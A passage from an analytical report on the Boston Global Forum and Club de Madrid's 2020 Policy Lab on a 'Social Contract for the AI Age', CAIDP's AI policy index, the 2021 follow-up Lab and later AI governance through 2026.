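Alexander Stubb, a former prime minister of Finland who became its president in 2024, told the Lab that Europe and the United States were "on the same side of the argument". He said they shared values and a respect for fundamental rights, and should unite on regulation so that the world got "digital democracies" rather than "digital dictatorships". He also called the EU a "regulatory superpower". Kim Campbell, a former prime minister of Canada on the same panel, returned to Rawls and the interests of the people most affected. She wanted an international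 system to protect people from deliberate lies, biased algorithms and digital exclusion.

Stubb's description fits governments' stated values better than their policies in 2020. Most of the large companies that Muñiz wanted to tax were American, and in June the US government had opened trade investigations into the digital taxes of several countries, including Spain. In July the EU's highest court had rejected the legal basis on which many companies sent personal data from the EU to the United States. Around the time of the Lab, Rotenberg reported in a *CAIDP* update that the EU's justice commissioner had said there was "no quick fix". Stubb and Muñiz could both be right, since allies with common values often quarrel over money and jurisdiction, but a comparison of the two sides needed to examine those quarrels.

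The Club's final report contains no such comparison. It covers European plans in some detail but does not mention the court ruling or describe any American law on data or AI. The choice of speakers partly explains the gap. Spain, Germany and the European Commission sent officials, but nobody on the programme represented the federal government of the United States or Canada. Dukakis said he expected the US election in November to produce leaders who understood the need for international cooperation, so he was evidently looking to the next administration.

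A few weeks later, the journalist Ramesh Jaura asked Nguyen how the American and European approaches compared. According to Jaura in *UN Insider*, Nguyen replied that BGF "integrates both sides of the Atlantic" and then described the aims of the Contract. The partners later returned to the subject. Club de Madrid's *Transatlantic approaches on AI and fundamental rights* (2022), a brief for their next Policy Lab in September 2021, sets out the EU and US approaches and warns that cooperation between them is not necessarily "a straightforward enterprise".

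### The final report

The partners had hoped to take their results to the UN's 75th anniversary discussions, as they announced in Boston Global Forum's *Leaders and distinguished thinkers will join the conference on The New Social* (2020). The UN held its main commemoration on 21 September, three days after the Lab ended, and the final report came out in December.

In the report, Club de Madrid wrote that the concluding session had called on its members and on world leaders to endorse the Contract. The Club's own summary of the last panel includes no such call, and no vote. Balkenende's closing remark was only that a new social contract depended on having the right partners. The clearest endorsement is in the Club's conclusions, where it undertook to continue working with BGF to:

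1. support efforts to regulate technology in a way that creates greater social trust;
2. strengthen an accountable and ethical system centred on human beings, with respect for human rights and a rules-based order;
3. work towards "Shared Societies", the Club's term for societies that include all identity groups, young people and women;
4. support efforts to turn the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation into a UN convention on AI;
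5. promote a transatlantic alliance to help the multilateral system manage the health crisis and other global challenges;
6. build on common transatlantic values to reach a consensus on how to govern digital technology;
7. support the Contract, the AIWS Innovation Network, AIWS City and a planned AI Ethics Index as "first steps" in transatlantic cooperation.

The fourth commitment is the most specific, and it adopts Choucri's position without addressing Nemitz's. The fifth is confusing because its alliance has a much wider purpose than the digital governance alliance the organisers had promised before the Lab. It also differs from the Contract in being transatlantic, since the Democratic Alliance described there has no geographical limit. India, Australia and Japan, all listed as founders in version 1.0, would not belong to a transatlantic alliance.

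The Club's endorsement also made it easier to present the Contract as joint work. In April 2021, Lagumdžija described the Contract as something "we designed as the Club of Madrid together with the Boston Global Forum", according to the transcript in Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021).

World leaders who relied on the Club's summary would have missed most of what the Contract proposes on enforcement. The summary includes four of the Contract's six implementation measures, leaving out the UN convention and the Democratic Alliance's role as enforcer. The Club wrote that governments should "promote" the Alliance but did not explain what the Alliance would do. It listed the convention among the commitments, but only as a way to "build global consensus", without the wording about obligating governments. The Club also omitted the independent audits of companies and the penalties for breaking rules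 on data ownership, though it kept the system to monitor and evaluate governments, companies and individuals.

Nguyen had given Jaura a much more ambitious account in October. He said panellists had agreed on an alliance to apply the Contract's standards and had discussed how it would enforce international laws and set up "Global Courts". The Club recorded none of this in December. It may have shortened the text for convenience, or its members may have been unwilling to endorse a global authority that no government had agreed to create.

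## What followed, from the 2020 index to 2026

Monitoring governments was the first of the Contract's measures to be put into practice. On 12 December 2020 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) published a ranking of national AI policies called the AI Social Contract Index. The Policy Lab's final report had come out two days earlier, according to CAIDP's review of the year, *2020*. CAIDP was then part of the Michael Dukakis Institute, and its director, Rotenberg, had signed the Contract. The ranking was presumably a renamed version of the "AI Ethics Index" that the Club had just promised to support.

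### The AI Social Contract Index

Rotenberg and a team of volunteers put the index together in a few months. They assessed the 25 largest economies and five other countries they considered influential: Estonia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and Singapore. For each country they answered twelve questions, giving one point for a yes, half a point for "partly" and nothing for a no or an unclear answer, so the highest possible score was 12.

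The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) paired some of the questions to separate what governments endorse from what they do. The table shows how many of the 30 countries got full marks on each question, counted from CAIDP's evaluation grid. The last column gives the metrics that *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) lists for the 2026 edition.

| | Question in 2020 | Full marks | Metric in 2026 |
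|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the country endorsed the OECD or G20 AI principles? | 25 | Same |
| 2 | Is it implementing them? | 0 | Same |
| 3 | Has it endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | 29 | Same |
| 4 | Is it implementing the Declaration? | 21 | Same |
| 5 | Can the public take a meaningful part in AI policy? | 12 | Same |
| 6 | Are the policy documents easy to get? | 16 | Same |
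| 7 | Does an independent body oversee AI? | 8 | Same |
| 8 | Does the national policy name goals such as fairness and the rule of law? | 15 | Public participation again, probably a slip |
| 9 | Do people have a legal right to algorithmic transparency? | 12 | Same |
| 10 | Does the country support the Universal Guidelines for AI? | 0 | Endorsed the Council of Europe's AI treaty |
| 11 | Does it support the Contract? | 0 | Implementing UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
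| 12 | Did its privacy regulator sponsor two international resolutions on AI? | 6 | Endorsed AI privacy guidance |

Algorithmic transparency means people can learn the logic, factors and data behind a decision about them. The Universal Guidelines are a 2018 statement, backed by more than 60 organisations, that would prohibit some uses of AI.

Germany came first with 10.5 points and was the only country in the highest of the five tiers. In its release notice, *CAIDP Publishes "Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values"*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy credited Germany's public participation, strong data protection and several independent agencies. Canada followed with 9.5. The United States scored 7.5, in the middle tier, China scored 5 and Kazakhstan came last with 2.5. The published ranking gives wrong totals for Poland and Turkey, each differing from the grid by half a point,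 but neither error changes a country's tier.

Despite its title, the index hardly measured support for the Contract. Only the eleventh question mentioned it, and no country could get a yes because, as CAIDP conceded, countries had no formal way to endorse it. Ten countries got a "partly" because CAIDP judged their policies similar to the Contract's aims, and the other 20 got a no. The 20 included the United States and the United Kingdom, which version 1.0 had proposed as founders of the Democratic Alliance. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, got a "partly", and the half point brought its total to 6, in the middle tier. Without it, the country would have tied with Indonesia and Taiwan in the tier below.

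The other eleven questions test countries against older norms, mainly the OECD principles and human rights law. In his foreword, Dukakis wrote that his institute and its partners would seek commitments to the Contract from national governments, and that the index would "measure our success". The index could not measure that success while the only available marks were "partly" and "no".

The results also show how hard it is to grade governments from documents. China, Russia and Turkey got full marks on the eighth question for the goals in their policies. Saudi Arabia got full marks for meaningful public participation, while the United Kingdom and the Netherlands got none. CAIDP acknowledged that endorsement is easy to measure but implementation is not. It gave no country full marks for implementing the OECD principles.

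CAIDP also monitored less than the Contract had called for. The signatories wanted to evaluate governments, companies and individuals, but CAIDP assessed only governments and said it had not tried to review private firms. Countries earned credit on the tenth question for limiting practices such as the scoring of citizens, so a government that followed the Contract by evaluating its citizens might have lost points in the index named after the Contract.

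### The index without the Contract

CAIDP separated from its first host, the Michael Dukakis Institute, in 2021. In April it was still holding events as "CAIDP at the Michael Dukakis Institute", as the institute's *Center for AI and Digital Policy* shows. By the end of the year it was a separate non-profit in Washington, and it received tax-exempt status on 20 December, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

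The name of the index also changed. When the second edition came out in February 2022, covering 50 countries, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) called it the Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index and omitted the words "Social Contract" when referring to the first edition. The Boston Global Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index 2021* (2022) did the same, and traced the index to the OECD principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a new UNESCO recommendation. CAIDP has since shortened the name to CAIDP Index. The third edition covered 75 countries, and the sixth, published in 2026, covered 90.

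By then the Contract had disappeared from the metrics. UNESCO's recommendation had replaced it as number eleven, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty had replaced the Universal Guidelines. CAIDP had good reason to make both changes, since governments had adopted the newer texts and a researcher can check whether a country has signed or acted on them. CAIDP still lists promoting the Universal Guidelines among its goals, along with supporting UNESCO's recommendation, the OECD principles, the EU's AI Act and the treaty, but it does not list the Contract.

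In the 2026 edition, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom formed the top tier. CAIDP moved the United States down to the third tier, where it had also been in 2020, and Rotenberg blamed the Trump administration's withdrawal from international AI commitments. In the trade press, *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggested that state laws had kept the country from falling further in a "prominent annual report", almost certainly CAIDP's.

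The index has users outside the group that created it. Utah's legislature hosts the summary of the third edition, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)'s *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023), on its website. Rotenberg quotes Alain Berset, the secretary general of the Council of Europe, as calling the index "a trusted global reference". This recognition came after CAIDP had left the institute and dropped the Contract's name, so it is weak evidence of how outsiders regard the Contract.

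### The second Policy Lab

BGF meanwhile moved on from the Contract to proposing an international agreement. Choucri suggested an "International Accord on AI" on the day CAIDP released the index, and Boston Global Forum's *Annoucement of the Artificial Intelligence International Accord Initiative* (2021) followed six weeks later. The Accord was the main subject of a second Policy Lab, which the partners held online on 7–9 September 2021. Ten Club members took part. Robin Kelly, a member of the US House of Representatives, gave the keynote, so this time the programme included someone from the federal government. The largest technology companies were again absent.

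Club de Madrid and the Boston Global Forum published *Fundamental Rights in AI & Digital Societies* (2021) with issues papers that three sub-committees of former leaders and experts had prepared. Paul Twomey, a former head of ICANN, wrote the first, on opportunities and threats for fundamental rights. He distinguished bias in how people write an algorithm from bias in the data it learns from, and thought the second received too little attention. His example was software that helps American local governments decide which families to investigate for child abuse. It learns from past reports, and people report Black families more often, so the software can reproduce that imbalance even if its code is sound. Twomey wanted more people to examine the data, including workers, who often know where it is wrong.

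The second paper, *Transatlantic approaches to protect fundamental rights in AI & digital spaces* (Choquette and Jones, 2021), compared Europe with the United States, which the 2020 report had not done. It described the EU as treating AI mainly as a matter of citizens' rights and the United States as treating it mainly as a matter of strategy. The European Commission had just proposed its AI Act, which would ban some uses, such as social scoring, and heavily regulate high-risk ones, but would not cover military AI. The United States had avoided comprehensive regulation, but in 2020 its Department of Defense adopted principles for military AI that kept humans responsible for what the systems do.

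Choquette and Jones concluded that the two approaches were "rather complementary than incompatible". This is true mostly because each side had made rules where the other had not. The EU and the United States disagreed on personal data, where both had a settled position. The EU wanted individuals to keep control of their data, while the United States let them sign it away to companies. Choquette and Jones acknowledged that this limited the scope for agreement and proposed starting with smaller steps. The two sides could agree on a definition of high-risk AI even if they regulated it differently, and each could recognise the other's certificates, so that an American company could get approval for the European market at home. Both steps would save companies money, and Jones was an executive at a data company, but the proposals are still sensible because officials can carry them out without first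 settling who owns personal data.

Nemitz led the third sub-committee. At the first Lab he had called global enforcement through the UN "a noble hope", and in Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum's *The elements & process for an international legal framework* (2021) his group set out how states might achieve it. The paper argues that nobody can enforce the more than 80 codes of AI ethics written by companies, governments and others, that no legislature has approved them, and that a company that ignores them gains an advantage over those that comply. National law solves these problems within a country, it says, but AI crosses borders too easily for that to be enough. The group therefore wanted a treaty, with ways to report on compliance, settle disputes and perhaps enforce the rules directly against companies. It named the law of the sea and the treaties on nuclear safety and non-proliferation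 as models.

To bring in China and Russia, the group suggested beginning with "governability", the ability of states to keep control of AI. Every government has an interest in that, and the group hoped a consensus on it could grow into an agreement on rights. But a government can want control over AI in order to control its citizens, so China could accept the part of the treaty on governability and refuse the part on rights. That November, China and the other members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that includes strong language on human rights but is not binding.

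The partners offered the measures in BGF's own text, the Framework for an AI International Accord, for "immediate review, assessment, refinement, and adoption by the international community", whereas Nemitz's group wanted states to begin with a mandate to explore whether an agreement was worth pursuing. In their conclusions, the partners called the Framework "a significant start" and also recommended small steps, especially across the Atlantic. They were more specific about regulation than the Club had been in 2020. They wanted rules that apply before a company deploys an AI system and audits afterwards, with requirements that depend on the risk.

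### From an alliance to a network

The partners also launched the Global Alliance for Digital Governance (GADG) at the Lab. Its name resembles that of the Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance, which was meant to enforce the Contract, but GADG is only a network that coordinates the work of governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. The partners wrote that it "includes" governments but named none. The panel that discussed it consisted of a member of the European Parliament, a former prime minister of Senegal, Nguyen, the head of a foundation and the head of a start-up.

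The partners were still looking for a way to enforce rules. They planned for GADG to coordinate the drafting of a "Global Law and Accord on AI and Digital" and to contribute ideas for a mechanism with "enough power to enforce them". A network is better suited to coordinating drafts and contributing ideas than to enforcement, and the partners could create one without waiting for any government.

The Lab also began a five-year plan. Club de Madrid announced that the two organisations would hold policy discussions of various sizes every year from 2021 to 2025, some on rights in general and others on particular uses of AI. The first would be the Club's annual Policy Dialogue on 27–29 October 2021, with BGF as one of the partners and a session on truth and freedom on digital platforms. The organisers planned to pass their recommendations to governments and international organisations, but the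 announcement includes no target for how many should adopt them.

As in 2020, a Vietnamese company with building plans sponsored the Lab. The sponsor, NovaWorld Phan Thiet, is a resort and housing development on Vietnam's southern coast. It presented itself to participants on the second day, and according to the final report it was developing AIWS City. The Contract had described the city as "all-digital", but it now had a developer with a physical site. In their conclusions, the partners wrote that AIWS City, their sponsor's project, would be "a practical model" for reconciling free speech with "a common truth". They did not explain how a city that did not yet exist would do this.

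The partners also revived the Contract's plan to reward good deeds, as the "Community Innovation Economy". They described it as an ecosystem in which people use AI and blockchain to create value for themselves and others, and which rewards both the creators and the users of the technology. It resembles the "AIWS Reward" currency that Nguyen had described a year earlier. It is more modest than the Contract's plan because it rewards innovation rather than good conduct in general.

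### The Contract's larger aims by 2026

In December 2020 CAIDP could cite endorsements of the Contract only from members of BGF and the Club, though it expected countries to follow "over time". Nine months later the partners called the Contract "a recognized tool" without saying who had recognised it. BGF's side also tended to read press coverage generously. A news list from the Michael Dukakis Institute uses the headline "Forbes: AIWS are the New Paths for Politics and Society" for an article whose own title begins "Developing Coherent AI Infrastructure". In January 2023 three of the signatories took up a newer document, the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights. In *Dukakis, Tuan, Pentland Say AI 'Bill Of Rights' Must Be Global*, Dukakis, Nguyen and Pentland (2023) argued for extending the idea to the whole world.

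The partners seemed to have their best chance of a transatlantic agreement at the end of 2020. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, accepted BGF's World Leader for Peace and Security award on 12 December, she proposed an EU–US agreement on AI as a "blueprint for regional and global standards". CAIDP recorded this as one of the events of its year. The Commission had already published the same proposal on 2 December, as CAIDP noted in the index, so BGF provided only the occasion. In June 2021 the EU and the United States set up a Trade and Technology Council, with AI standards on its agenda. Five years later Rotenberg described an American government that had left 66 international organisations and replaced democratic values with "AI dominance" as its aim. This change also makes an alliance of democracies harder to build, because version 1.0 listed the United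 States first among the founders.

The most important binding agreement came from the Council of Europe, whose work on AI Peggy Valcke had described at the first Lab. Its 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is open to countries outside Europe. In May 2026, Rotenberg counted 45 countries that had "signed or ratified" it, presumably including the 27 members of the EU, which signed as a bloc. The count does not show how many countries are bound, because a signature commits a government to little until its parliament ratifies the treaty. It also includes the United States, which signed under President Biden but, according to Rotenberg, has since withdrawn from the work on the treaty.

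The treaty does part of what the Contract's signatories wanted. States that ratify it must keep AI consistent with human rights and provide remedies for harm, but they keep control of their own AI policy and are not subject to a global authority. The Council of Europe had set up the committee that did the preparatory work in September 2019, a year before the Contract. The committee's chair, Gregor Strojin, took part in the 2021 Lab, which shows that the two efforts were in contact but not that either influenced the other. The closest link is CAIDP, which Rotenberg credits with contributing to the drafting of the treaty and campaigning for it.

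The UN has had a scientific panel on AI since 2025. The panel can advise member states but not bind them, so it falls far short of the convention that Choucri called for.
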